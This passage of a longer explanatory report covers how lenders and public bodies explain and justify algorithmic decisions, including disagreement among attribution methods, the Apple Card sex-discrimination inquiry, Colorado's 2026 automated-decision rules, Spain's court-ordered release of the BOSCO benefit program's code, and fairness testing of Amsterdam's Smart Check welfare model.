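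One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. The applicant can ask for a raise, but she can only wait for her length of residence to increase. Another assumption is that lenders can put different features on a common scale by looking only at their data. The score converts euros and years into points, which measure how much weight the bank gives each, not how hard each is for her to gain. She could gain fifty points by staying at the same address for five years or by earning an extra 12,500 euros, and a nurse on a fixed pay scale would choose differently from a freelancer.

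The researchers also question the assumption that a feature affects only the credit decision. An applicant who stays at her address to improve her chances of credit may have to turn down a better job elsewhere. Finally, the advice relies on the assumptions that the model will stay the same, that increasing a favorable feature never lowers the score, and that the outcome is a simple yes or no. If the bank retrains its model next year, she may have spent the year improving something that no longer helps her application.

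To choose reasons that suit a particular applicant, the lender would have to know a lot about her life. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this, because explanations are supposed to respect people's autonomy, yet a lender can tailor them only by prying into people's circumstances or deciding for them what they can reasonably change. The argument is strongest against notices meant as advice. It is weaker if the applicant mainly wants to find an error, because a wrong entry is worth knowing about whether or not she could have changed it.

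### When explanation methods disagree

The invented score is a sum, so once the bank has chosen a comparison, the arithmetic settles the ranking. In more complex models features interact, and the method of explanation matters too. Suppose the bank adds a rule that a missed payment combined with less than three years at an address costs an extra 60 points. The applicant meets both conditions. Leaving aside what each costs separately, there are at least three defensible ways to divide the 60 points between them:

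- If the method corrects one feature at a time in her file, each is responsible for all 60, because fixing either one removes the penalty.
- If it starts with someone who has neither problem and adds one at a time, each is responsible for 0, because neither triggers the penalty alone.
- SHAP averages over both orders and assigns 30 to each.

If her low income takes 40 points off her score, it is the least important of the three factors under the first method and the most important under the other two. All three methods describe the model accurately, but they measure different things, and the word "reason" doesn't specify which of these a lender should measure.

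Such disagreements also occur with real data. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, and found that they often gave different answers about which features mattered most. The data scientists they consulted had no principled way to resolve these differences and relied on rules of thumb, such as trusting a method they already liked.

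This is a nuisance for an engineer debugging her own model, but Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that it is much more serious when the people giving and receiving the explanation have opposing interests. A refused applicant wants grounds for a challenge, and the bank would rather not supply them. The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings and the comparison, so it can pick a convenient explanation without lying. The applicant sees only the result and cannot tell whether the bank has done this. An examiner with access to the model could check, but could also test the model directly and so would have little need for the bank's explanation.

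If the invented bank worries about complaints from migrants, it will prefer not to list years at address first. It could compare the applicant with people who barely passed, which puts missed payments first, and give only that reason. But if it has to give two reasons, years at address appears under all three comparisons. So a duty to disclose several reasons already restricts what the bank can hide, at least when the score has few factors.

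The CFPB could further restrict how lenders choose the reasons they give for a refusal by prescribing the method. It could require them to compare the applicant with people who barely qualified and, for complex models, to use one attribution method with fixed settings. Two honest analysts would then get the same list of reasons. The method would still be somewhat arbitrary, but so are many accounting rules, which people accept because companies can't switch rules whenever the results look bad.

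Lenders could still get around a fixed method by changing how they define features. The bank could split "missed payments" into "missed payments in the past year" and "missed payments before that" and divide the 25 points equally between them. Each would then account for 12.5 points and rank below income and residence. A good rule would therefore have to group related features before ranking them. Lenders could avoid most of these problems by using a score simple enough to disclose every factor with its points, as the German agency SCHUFA now does.

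Bordt and colleagues would prefer regulators to ask what they want explanations to achieve, and then consider whether something else would achieve it better. The obvious alternative for detecting discrimination is to compare the decisions themselves, as New York's regulator did in the Apple Card dispute.

### The Apple Card accusation

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. Apple advertised it as "created by Apple, not a bank", but Goldman Sachs decided who got a card and on what terms. On 7 November, the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's. They filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses own most property in common. He accused the bank of sex discrimination and blamed its algorithm.

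Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his credit limit was ten times his wife's and that it was "hard to get to a human for a correction", PaymentsJournal reports. Within days, the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

Before that, customers had found out very little. Hansson said that a customer service agent could explain neither the algorithm nor the difference in limits. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services, federal law requires lenders to explain refusals, but not the amount or terms of credit they grant. Hansson's wife had been given a card, so the bank didn't have to explain her limit. Customers also had to wait six months before they could appeal their limits, a rule the bank dropped after the complaints.

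The department investigated whether the bank had discriminated against women. It read several thousand pages of records, interviewed complainants and obtained data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. Its analysts looked for deliberate discrimination and for neutral-looking policies that lead to unequal outcomes.

They used regression analysis, which estimates how much one characteristic matters when others are held equal. Suppose men's limits average 8,000 dollars and women's 6,000. If a man and a woman with the same income, debts and credit history still get the same limit, the gap comes from differences in those characteristics. If the woman gets less, the lender needs to explain the difference. Comparing one couple can't settle the question, because two people nearly always differ in several ways at once.

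In March 2021, the department reported that it had found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The bank could also explain its decision on everyone who had complained to the department, citing factors such as credit score, debt, income and missed payments. Many couples believed shared finances entitled them to equal terms, but the spouses usually had different credit histories. In some cases, only one spouse was named on the mortgage.

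The bank could explain its decisions to a regulator, so the algorithm was not a black box in the sense Hansson feared. But the bank had not explained those decisions to its customers, and the department criticised it for this. A notice giving "short credit history" as the reason might have spared Hansson's wife some confusion, but it would not have shown whether the bank treated women fairly, since a discriminatory lender could have sent her the same notice.

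The finding deserves some weight because the dataset is large, but outsiders can't check the analysis, since the report does not list the characteristics that the analysts held equal or give the size of any remaining gap. A lender can also treat people with equal credit histories equally even when unfairness shaped those histories. The department made this point itself, noting, for example, that payday lenders often don't report loans that customers repay, while unpaid ones frequently appear in credit reports, so borrowers who depend on such loans can damage their record but hardly improve it.

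The dispute also changed what the bank told people. Apple's website began to describe the data that Goldman Sachs used. In June 2020, the companies started a programme that gave some refused applicants step-by-step instructions, such as paying off overdue balances. It offered stronger recourse than a list of reasons because it promised approval to those who completed the steps. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by the time of the report, and nearly 5,000 had been approved.

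### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

In a circular of May 2022, the CFPB said that lenders may not use a complex model if they can't give specific and accurate reasons for its refusals, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. It added in a footnote that lenders who rely on post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models.

A second circular, in September 2023, dealt with the sample forms in Regulation B, which contain a checklist of common reasons. Lenders are not allowed to tick the closest match if the real reason is not listed. If a lender lowers someone's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender should give details of the purchases that counted against her.

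In May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other guidance documents. The act and Regulation B did not change, and the official comment still requires lenders to disclose the factors they actually scored. A bank that invents plausible reasons for a neural network's refusals is still breaking the law. But the federal guidance saying that a model's complexity doesn't excuse lenders from this requirement is no longer in effect, and a bank's lawyers may read the withdrawal as a sign that the agency won't enforce it.

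### Colorado's new law

Colorado will soon require explanations for many more decisions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that materially influences decisions on lending, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential public services. It replaces a 2024 law that never took effect and applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

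The Colorado law covers any computation on personal data that produces a score for use in a decision, whether or not it involves machine learning, apart from listed exceptions such as calculators and some spreadsheets. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it would therefore probably cover the invented bank's formula even if a person had written it.

Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the deployer must describe the decision and the technology's role in it in plain language. It must also tell people how to find out which types and sources of data it used, how to correct wrong data and how to ask for a human review. The reviewer must look at the primary evidence and know the principal factors behind the system's output, and must not default to that output. This standard is sensible because a reviewer who looks at an applicant's bank statements could discover that she never missed a payment. However, deployers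 must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Colorado's statute doesn't mention principal reasons. The state's attorney general, who must adopt detailed rules by 1 January, added them in a draft of 11 August, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026). The draft would require deployers to state the principal reasons specifically and disclose any score on which the outcome was based, with the data behind it. A deployer that couldn't accurately explain the reasons would be breaking the law, which is close to the position the CFPB took in 2022 and later abandoned. The draft prescribes no method for ranking reasons, so deployers would still choose the comparison.

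The draft accepted "credit score and length of employment" as a sufficiently specific reason. Commenting on a revised draft of 6 October, Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, the researcher Kerry Thornhill objects to giving categories of data instead of reasons. An applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If she learns that her file shows four months of relevant experience and the employer wanted twelve, she can dispute the record or the requirement. The same criticism applies to "length of residence" in a federal credit notice.

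Colorado's new law adds less for refused loans than it does in other areas. A lender that sends the federal notice doesn't have to send a second one, but the August draft would require the lender to add information about data sources, correction and review. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) lists showing customers the data behind a refusal among the main changes for banks.

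Someone in the position of Hansson's wife might gain more, since the law also covers materially worse terms that are likely to limit a person's access to credit. But the terms must be worse than those for "similarly situated" consumers, and it is hard for a customer to show this when she sees only her own offer and her husband's.

Business groups have objected to disclosing scores. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that people could use a score to work out how a model operates, and asks the state to require disclosure only of the categories of data behind it. One person's score reveals very little, but a few applicants who compared their files and scores could work out a formula as simple as the invented bank's, including the points for each year at an address. A bank would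 see this as a leak, but a tenants' group might consider it the law's most useful effect. Complex models are much harder to reconstruct this way.

At a hearing on 26 October, business groups asked for changes and more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The privacy organisation EPIC and two other groups asked for stronger rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving a company 60 days to correct a violation. Under ECOA, by contrast, refused borrowers can sue lenders themselves.

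The starting date isn't entirely certain either. The AI company xAI has challenged Colorado's AI legislation in court, and Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that a court order has paused enforcement until a judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has 28 days after the rulemaking ends to file that request, so the ruling may come after 1 January.

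## BOSCO: releasing a benefit program's source code to the public in Spain

Credit laws mostly give information to people whom a lender has refused, but Civio, a Madrid non-profit that investigates public bodies, sought information on behalf of the whole public. In 2018, it asked Spain's government for the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Source code is the text in which programmers write a program's instructions. Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the code in September 2025.

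### What BOSCO checks

Households can get the discount if their income is below a limit. The limit depends on household size and is higher in special circumstances, such as disability or single parenthood. Some groups qualify whatever they earn, including large families and pensioners on the minimum pension.

Customers apply to their electricity company, which enters their details into the ministry's software. BOSCO checks the details against connected databases, including tax and social security records, and reports whether the applicant meets the requirements to the company. Programmers coded these requirements by hand, so the EU's AI Act probably doesn't cover BOSCO.

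The Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for publicly funded software to be open, reports in *The social value of the freedom to study source code* that nearly 1.5 million recipients got the discount after existing recipients had to register again by the end of 2018. That compares with 2.4 million under the old scheme and an estimated 4.5 million who met the criteria. These figures don't show how many people BOSCO wrongly refused, because the government had also tightened the rules and many eligible households may never have applied.

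Individual cases are better evidence of errors in BOSCO. Civio's own online calculator for the discount gave people a second answer to compare with BOSCO's. If the two disagreed, people could check the published rules to see which was wrong. Several refused applicants contacted Civio. One was a retired widow who had applied on the basis of her income, which was too high. According to FSFE, her status as a retired widow entitled her to the discount anyway, but BOSCO rejected her automatically. Civio later told the Supreme Court that BOSCO wrongly refused widows and asked large families for a form of consent that the rules did not require.

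### Seven years of litigation

Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results, source code and any other document that would show how it worked. The ministry didn't reply, so Civio complained to Spain's transparency council in November 2018. The ministry then argued, among other things, that source code was not public information because it was neither "content" nor a "document".

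In February 2019 the council found that the ministry had barely explained its security concerns, and ordered it to release everything requested except the code, which the council considered protected by intellectual property law. The ministry sent Civio a functional analysis, which described what the program was meant to do and how, and a set of test cases, which listed situations an applicant might be in and how BOSCO should respond to each.

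Civio sued for the code and lost twice. In December 2021, the first court held that the two documents already showed how BOSCO worked, and that refused applicants could still challenge the decision itself. It also said that when BOSCO lacked the data to reach a result, applicants were asked for documents rather than refused. But the ministerial order on the procedure, in the version the Supreme Court later quoted, requires the electricity company to reject the application in that situation.

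The National Court dismissed Civio's appeal in April 2024, relying on a report by the official whose unit ran BOSCO. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) reproduces the report, in which the official warned that attackers could find an unknown flaw in the code and exploit it undetected. They might read or alter records of people's income, disabilities or experience of gender violence, try to get into the ministry's other databases, or use its computers to mine cryptocurrency. The risk to the records of abused women deserved a serious answer, although Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) gives prominence to the mining claim, which is easy to mock.

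### How the Supreme Court weighed the objections

Spain's transparency law lets authorities withhold information that would harm certain interests, such as public security or intellectual property. They must justify any refusal, keep it proportionate, and consider the public interest in disclosure. According to Civio, which won the case and quotes the judgment at length, the Supreme Court found that the lower courts had not weighed the potential harm against that public interest.

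The judges saw only a "mere risk of potential harm" to intellectual property, because the government had not explained how disclosure would cause that harm. They also considered intellectual property protection weaker when a public body owns the program and uses it to provide a service, without selling it.

The judges accepted that publishing code can create security risks, but reasoned that developers can generally foresee these risks and design the software to withstand them. If the possibility of an attack justified refusal, authorities could veto every request for source code. The judges added that outside experts may find weaknesses that the authorities have missed, and cited Spain's Covid contact-tracing app as an example. They admitted that this benefit was as hypothetical as the risk. The judgment therefore rejects an automatic security exception, but it does not establish that BOSCO's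 code is safe to publish.

The objection about personal data was easier to answer. The code contains the rules for processing applications, and the applicants' records are stored separately, so Civio could receive the code without the records.

At the hearing in July 2025, Civio said that if it could not have the whole program, it wanted at least the part that makes the decision, so that it could compare the conditions with the law. Releasing only that part would probably have given the public most of the benefit at a much lower risk, since an attacker would be more interested in how BOSCO logs users in and connects to the tax database. But if BOSCO misread a pension record before applying the conditions, the mistake would be in the part that stayed secret. The court ordered the whole code released.

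### "Digital democracy" and the limits of the ruling

The judges placed the case in what they called a "digital democracy", in which transparency, participation and accountability also apply to the software that public authorities use. Authorities must "explain in an understandable way the functioning of the algorithms" behind decisions that affect citizens, so that people can know about public management, monitor it and take part in it. This is a duty to the public at large, much like the one Huang and Grote derive from the legitimacy of public power.

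The order to publish BOSCO's source code lets experts monitor the program on citizens' behalf. Most citizens can't read source code, so publishing it does not explain the program to them. Publication also does not give anyone a say in where the income limit should be.

Several features of BOSCO strengthened Civio's case, and other systems may lack them. BOSCO works automatically and gives no reasons with its answer. One mistake in it can deny thousands of people the discount, which the judges called a "multiplier effect", and no independent authority checks such programs. The government also owned BOSCO. The judges require a new weighing of interests in each case, so Civio goes too far when it writes that the ruling applies to any algorithm that public administrations use and that affects citizens. A company that licenses its software to a ministry would have a stronger intellectual property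 claim, and a tax office could argue that publishing its fraud checks would help people evade them.

The ruling also does not bind other countries. FSFE notes that since 2016, French law has treated source code as a document that authorities must release in certain circumstances, although French courts have sometimes blocked access. In the Netherlands, a volunteer failed to get the code of an app that streams parliamentary debates.

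### Does BOSCO decide anything?

The government maintained throughout that BOSCO is only a tool. On this view, the law sets the conditions, BOSCO helps the electricity company check them, and an applicant who disagrees should prove that she meets the conditions, not that the program malfunctioned. *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*, a commentary from the legal publisher El Derecho, also describes BOSCO as a tool that gives companies information about vulnerable consumers. Civio replied that no official takes part in the assessment, so the program decides. Civio also argued that the code works as a regulation, because it translates the law into the conditions that applicants face.

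The Supreme Court sided with Civio on the practical question and treated BOSCO as making decisions automatically. That seems right, because the company's employee sees a field that reads "meets the requirements" or "does not meet the requirements", and the procedure does not require her to reassess the case. The CJEU took a similar view of SCHUFA's credit scores.

The government's argument holds to some extent for people who have the time and knowledge to appeal. The widow could win by showing that the rules entitled her to the discount. But she would first have to know that the refusal was wrong, and winning would not correct the program for other widows.

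### After the ruling

Civio won the case, but its *Management Report 2025* states that the government had still not delivered the code by the end of that year, and lists enforcing the judgment among the aims for 2026. So more than seven years after the first request, the litigation had not yet revealed any further errors in BOSCO. Such delays are common in Spain. Between 2015 and March 2025, Civio counted 324 cases in which central government bodies failed to comply with transparency rulings, and 942 at regional and local level.

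The delay also affects what people can prove with the code. In 2018, Civio asked for the version then in use. If the ministry has since corrected the widows' problem, a newer version may not show that it existed, and people refused under the old version would have no way to show why. Authorities could avoid this by archiving every version with its dates of use.

Public bodies have raised familiar objections to later requests. In Galicia, Civio asked for the model behind an AI system that matches unemployed people with job offers. The regional government and the region's transparency commission refused, and Civio took the case to the regional high court. Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026) reported in September that both bodies argue publication would cost them their "return on investment" and cite unspecified security problems. The security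 argument looks weak after the BOSCO judgment. The investment argument may be an attempt to distinguish this case from BOSCO, which the Supreme Court gave less protection partly because it was not a commercial product.

Parliament could also narrow the ruling. The government had proposed a law to strengthen the secrecy of the tax administration's algorithms, but the bill lapsed because of the general election, according to El Derecho's *El [mal] uso de los algoritmos por la Administración tributaria*.

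### What experts can find in the code

Suppose BOSCO contained this instruction: "If the person applied on the basis of income, refuse if income is above the limit." (The line is invented, but it would produce the widow's refusal.) A programmer who knew the rules would notice that the instruction never checks whether the applicant qualifies on other grounds. She would also know that it affects everyone in the same position, which she could not learn from a single refusal letter.

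The two documents that the ministry released in 2019 might not reveal such a mistake. The functional analysis describes what the program should do, so it could state the rule correctly even if a programmer implemented it wrongly. The test cases probably omit any situation that the developers forgot. The first court was therefore too confident that these documents could show whether BOSCO worked properly.

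Another option would be to let outsiders test the program without reading its source code. The ministry could set up a copy of BOSCO with fictional records, and Civio could submit invented households. The Supreme Court's summary of the rules mentions six special circumstances, such as disability, and three main groups that qualify whatever their income. These nine yes-or-no facts have 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Testing each combination with six household sizes and two incomes, one just below the limit and one just above it, would require 512 × 6 × 2 = 6,144 households. A computer could easily compare BOSCO's answers with those of Civio's calculator.

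Such a test would probably have found the widows' problem in 2018 and avoided most of the security objection. It would not show why an answer was wrong, and it could miss mistakes that occur only in unusual records, such as a pension that started in the middle of the year. Reading the code is better for finding those mistakes. But a government seriously worried about attacks could offer test access quickly, and Spain's government had seven years to do so during the court case.

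BOSCO is also an unusually good candidate for disclosure because the discount's rules are public, so an expert can check the code against them and identify errors. If the invented bank published its formula, everyone could see the 50-point penalty for a missed payment, but no law sets the size of that penalty, so publication could start an argument about the number without settling it.

### What the code leaves out

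The code would do little to show a refused applicant what went wrong in her own case. Even if she could read it, she would also need the records BOSCO had found about her. If the tax database counted her son's wages twice, the program could apply every rule correctly and still refuse her.

A sentence such as "Your household's income is 400 euros above the limit for three people" would help a refused applicant more than the source code would. She would then know which figure to check. BOSCO has to compare the income with the limit anyway, so the ministry could presumably add this sentence to its answer easily. Such an explanation fits the CJEU's view of complex formulas in the Austrian credit score case. The Spanish judges, by contrast, were considering a watchdog's request for the means to check a program.

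Source code reveals even less about a system that has learned its rules from data. If the invented bank's score came from machine learning, the program might only say "multiply each feature by its weight and add the results", which any lender could use. The weights of 4, 10 and −50 would be in a separate file, and without them someone reading the code couldn't tell that the bank penalises people who have recently moved.

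A neural network stays opaque even when its weights are published. Outsiders would also have to run it on suitable data to find out how it treats different groups, and they would need the training data to investigate why. Releasing the weights can also expose personal information, because some models memorise parts of their training records. The Supreme Court's separation between the program and people's data may therefore not hold for a job-matching model trained on unemployed people's files.

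### Individual and collective contestation

Civio's lawsuit differs from an ordinary appeal because it could help people who never complained. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) examined this difference by interviewing 14 experts on AI regulation and design from European universities and public institutions. The experts sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or challenge decisions. They also discussed a French algorithm that selects welfare recipients for fraud checks, taking the perspectives of the agency and of a fictional recipient the algorithm had flagged.

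Based on the interviews, the researchers distinguish individual contestation, in which someone challenges a decision about themselves, from collective contestation, in which people work together to challenge a system or its underlying policy. Either can go through the courts or other channels, such as an ombudsman. The researchers also distinguish descriptive explanations, which cover how a system works, from normative ones, which give the reasons for its rules and use. The experts thought normative explanations were better at prompting political debate, since an accurate description of a system doesn't show that its decisions are legitimate.

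Several experts doubted that individual appeals could change a system. One said that people who appeal want to fight for their own privacy, which is "very different from fighting for privacy with a big P". These experts thought collective action, such as class actions, was more effective against patterns of bad decisions, but that EU law had not explored it enough. They also worried that agencies would face a flood of complaints if they explained their decisions properly, and that some people would game the system.

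The study describes how specialists think but provides little evidence about what works. The researchers recruited participants partly through their own contacts. The welfare recipient was fictional, so nobody with experience of a fraud check took part. The preference for collective action is plausible, but the interviews contain no comparison of actual appeals and class actions.

BOSCO supports the experts' view in that no single widow's appeal could have established a right to the code for everyone. It also complicates that view, because Civio learned of the problem from individuals who had been refused, so the collective challenge depended on people noticing something wrong with their own results. The lawsuit needed only a descriptive explanation, because the law had already answered the normative question of who deserves the discount. Someone who thinks the income limit is too low would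 gain nothing from the code and would have to persuade the government to change the rule.

Schmude and colleagues recommend letting the public deliberate on such choices while a system is still being designed, and suggest discussing values and policies before technical details. This would suit a learned fraud model better than BOSCO, because the fraud model's designers choose what counts as suspicious, while BOSCO's programmers were only supposed to implement the law.

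### Public registers

Civio could ask for BOSCO's code because it knew that BOSCO existed. To help people find out about less visible systems, Civio and its partners want Spain to create a mandatory national register of algorithms. Other countries already have public registers. The Netherlands opened one in December 2022, in which public bodies describe an algorithm's purpose, legal basis, data and the role of human staff. Britain introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021, with a short description of each tool for the general public and a more detailed one for specialists. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with people directly.

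The main weakness of algorithm registers has been coverage. The Dutch register began with only about a hundred algorithms and no general legal duty to register, although it has grown considerably since. Britain made its standard mandatory for central government departments in 2024, but in March 2025 a parliamentary committee complained that public bodies had published only 33 records by that January. Nobody has a complete list of the algorithms in use, so the share these records represent can't be known. The number of entries also doesn't show whether claimants or journalists read them.

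A register entry for BOSCO would probably have stated that the program checks applicants against the legal conditions for the discount. This would have accurately described what the ministry intended, but it would not have revealed the widows' problem. An entry would be more useful if it included independent test results, the number of refusals and the share overturned on appeal. A sudden rise in successful appeals by widows could then alert outsiders to the problem.

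## Amsterdam's welfare check: an interpretable model put up for debate

While Civio was fighting in court for BOSCO's code, Amsterdam gave journalists far more without a lawsuit. The city was developing Smart Check, a machine-learning model to select welfare applications for investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the newsroom asked for documents, code and data in January 2023 and was surprised when the city complied immediately. The city later ran the journalists' tests on its confidential records. MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw joined the investigation, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reproduces its main article.

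The city had reason to be careful because an algorithm had played a part in a national scandal over childcare benefits. The authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and the Dutch government resigned in 2021. In Amsterdam, a caseworker read each welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases, and projected savings of 2.4 million euros a year.

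### A sum of curves

Smart Check used 15 features, including a person's assets, the number of addresses on file and whether they had applied for or received benefits before. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic background. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

They chose an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a type of model that people can read almost as easily as the invented bank's credit score. The bank's formula adds 4 points for every thousand euros of income, however high the income already is. An EBM also adds up contributions from each feature, but it replaces the fixed rate with a curve, so an extra thousand euros can matter a lot at one level and not at all at another:

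total = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅) + a few pair terms

risk score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Each f is a curve that anyone can plot, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its contribution on the vertical axis. The second line converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that the baseline is −0.40. An applicant's savings add 0.35, her earlier applications add 0.25, her three addresses add 0.10, and everything else adds nothing. Her total is 0.30 and her risk score is 0.574, so the model flags her. If a single address adds nothing, she would have scored 0.550 with one address and not been flagged. Unlike a LIME explanation of a neural network, this breakdown is the model's actual calculation.

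A pair term represents the combined effect of two features, such as large savings and a recent move, and can be plotted as a grid of colours. Fifteen features form 105 possible pairs, so designers normally keep only a few.

To find the curves, the computer starts with flat lines. It fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors, using only one feature, and adds a fraction of the result to that feature's curve. It then does the same for the next feature, going through the whole list thousands of times. Rotterdam's welfare model used XGBoost, which also builds its predictions from many small trees, but each tree can mix several features, so no feature has its own curve. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) reports that an advisory panel convened by the non-profit Algorithm Audit judged that model too complex to meet the requirement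 that authorities can explain whom they select.

The best-known example of experts using such curves comes from medicine. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model of this family that predicted deaths from pneumonia and had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk. Hospitals had treated asthma patients more intensively, so fewer of them died. A doctor who saw the asthma term could recognise the mistake and remove the term, but the same pattern could have stayed hidden in a neural network.

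Reading a curve takes some caution, though. If people with many addresses also tend to have many earlier applications, training can split the effect between the two curves in different ways. A curve that rises with the number of addresses shows a correlation with past findings of error, which isn't a reason to suspect people who move often.

### Does a readable model predict less well?

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that on structured data with meaningful features, simple models usually perform about as well as complex ones after careful work on the data. Many engineers had assumed that they must give up accuracy to get a model people can follow. Rudin also argued that post-hoc explanations cannot make up for an opaque model, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it, and one that doesn't is wrong about somebody. She therefore proposed that nobody should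 use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well.

Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The company keeps the formula secret, and the score can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin compared it with a rule short enough to memorise, which predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. On records from Broward County, Florida, the rule was about as accurate as COMPAS.

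That standard was low, since COMPAS is wrong about roughly one person in three. The example also shows that interpretability can be uncomfortable, because anyone who reads the rule can see that it predicts that a 19-year-old man will offend even if he has a clean record. Many people would call that unjust, however accurate the rule is.

The credit example came from a 2018 competition in which FICO, the American credit-scoring company, asked entrants to build a black box and explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead. It combined small scores for themes such as missed payments and was about as accurate as the black boxes the team had tried on the same data.

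More recent tests on tabular data (records in rows and columns, like a welfare file) support Rudin only in part. In 2025, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven models built from curves with seven common alternatives on twenty datasets, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But in TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets launched the same year, the EBM ranked below the best boosted trees and neural networks. The ranking mainly reflects how often one method beats another, so a model can rank low even if most of its losses are narrow.

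The competition has also become stronger. TabPFN, described in *Nature* in January 2025, is a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. It reads a new table and makes predictions without producing any formula for that table, and it did especially well on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. In February 2026, the developers of a similar model, TabICLv2, reported that it beat the previous leader on TabArena without any tuning. Amsterdam's 3,400 cases fall within the range where such models do best. A city that started today would probably give up some accuracy by choosing an EBM, though how much depends on its data. (Researchers have asked citizens' juries how much accuracy they would trade for an explanation, which a later section covers.)

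The claim fails for images and language. One pixel means nothing by itself, and a model that adds up one curve per pixel could not recognise a cat that had moved to the other side of the picture. How the word "not" changes a sentence depends on the words around it. Rudin and others have built image classifiers that justify a result by showing similar parts of known pictures, but these still rely on an opaque network to measure similarity.

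Smart Check can't settle the dispute, because the investigation compared it with caseworkers, not with an opaque model trained on the same cases. An opaque model would also have had to learn from the same records, which were a serious weakness. The city admitted that its labels for past cases were open to subjective interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, warned that a model trained on past investigations inherits the investigators' biases.

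### Four ways to count a wrong suspicion

The city tested whether the model treated groups equally, which required it to choose what to count. The journalists calculated four measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
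| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the second measure and non-Dutch applicants on the other three. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

With this choice, applicants who did not need investigating could still face different chances of being flagged depending on their group, even if the city achieved equality on its own measure. The last two rows imply that 13.70 / 0.2586 = 53 percent of the Dutch applicants did not need investigating, compared with 17.68 / 0.4388 = 40 percent of the others. If the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of all applicants in each group, a Dutch applicant who did not need investigating would have a 15 / 53 = 28 percent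 chance of being flagged, compared with 15 / 40 = 37 percent for a non-Dutch applicant. To equalise those chances, the city would have had to accept a gap on its own measure. The 53 and 40 percent also come from human judgments, so they may already contain the bias that the city was trying to measure.

In its first test, on applications from 2021 and 2022, the model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which is rare, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

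The team tried to correct the model by reweighting the training data. Suppose 100 past cases include 40 people with a non-Western nationality, 28 of whom needed investigating, and 60 with a Western one, 30 of whom did. Overall, 58 percent needed investigating. The standard technique counts each of the 28 as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 12 non-Western applicants as 1.4, and adjusts the Western cases in the opposite direction, so that both groups show 58 percent. The computer then refits all the curves. After Amsterdam's version of this, the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared. But full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often than others, fared worse than before. The city later said, in a comment published by the Pulitzer Center, that its bias analysis had not looked at parenthood.

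The evidence for these gaps came from counting outcomes by group, which the city could have done just as well for a neural network. Nobody could have found them by studying the model's curves, because nationality and gender were not among its 15 features and so had no curves.

### The live pilot

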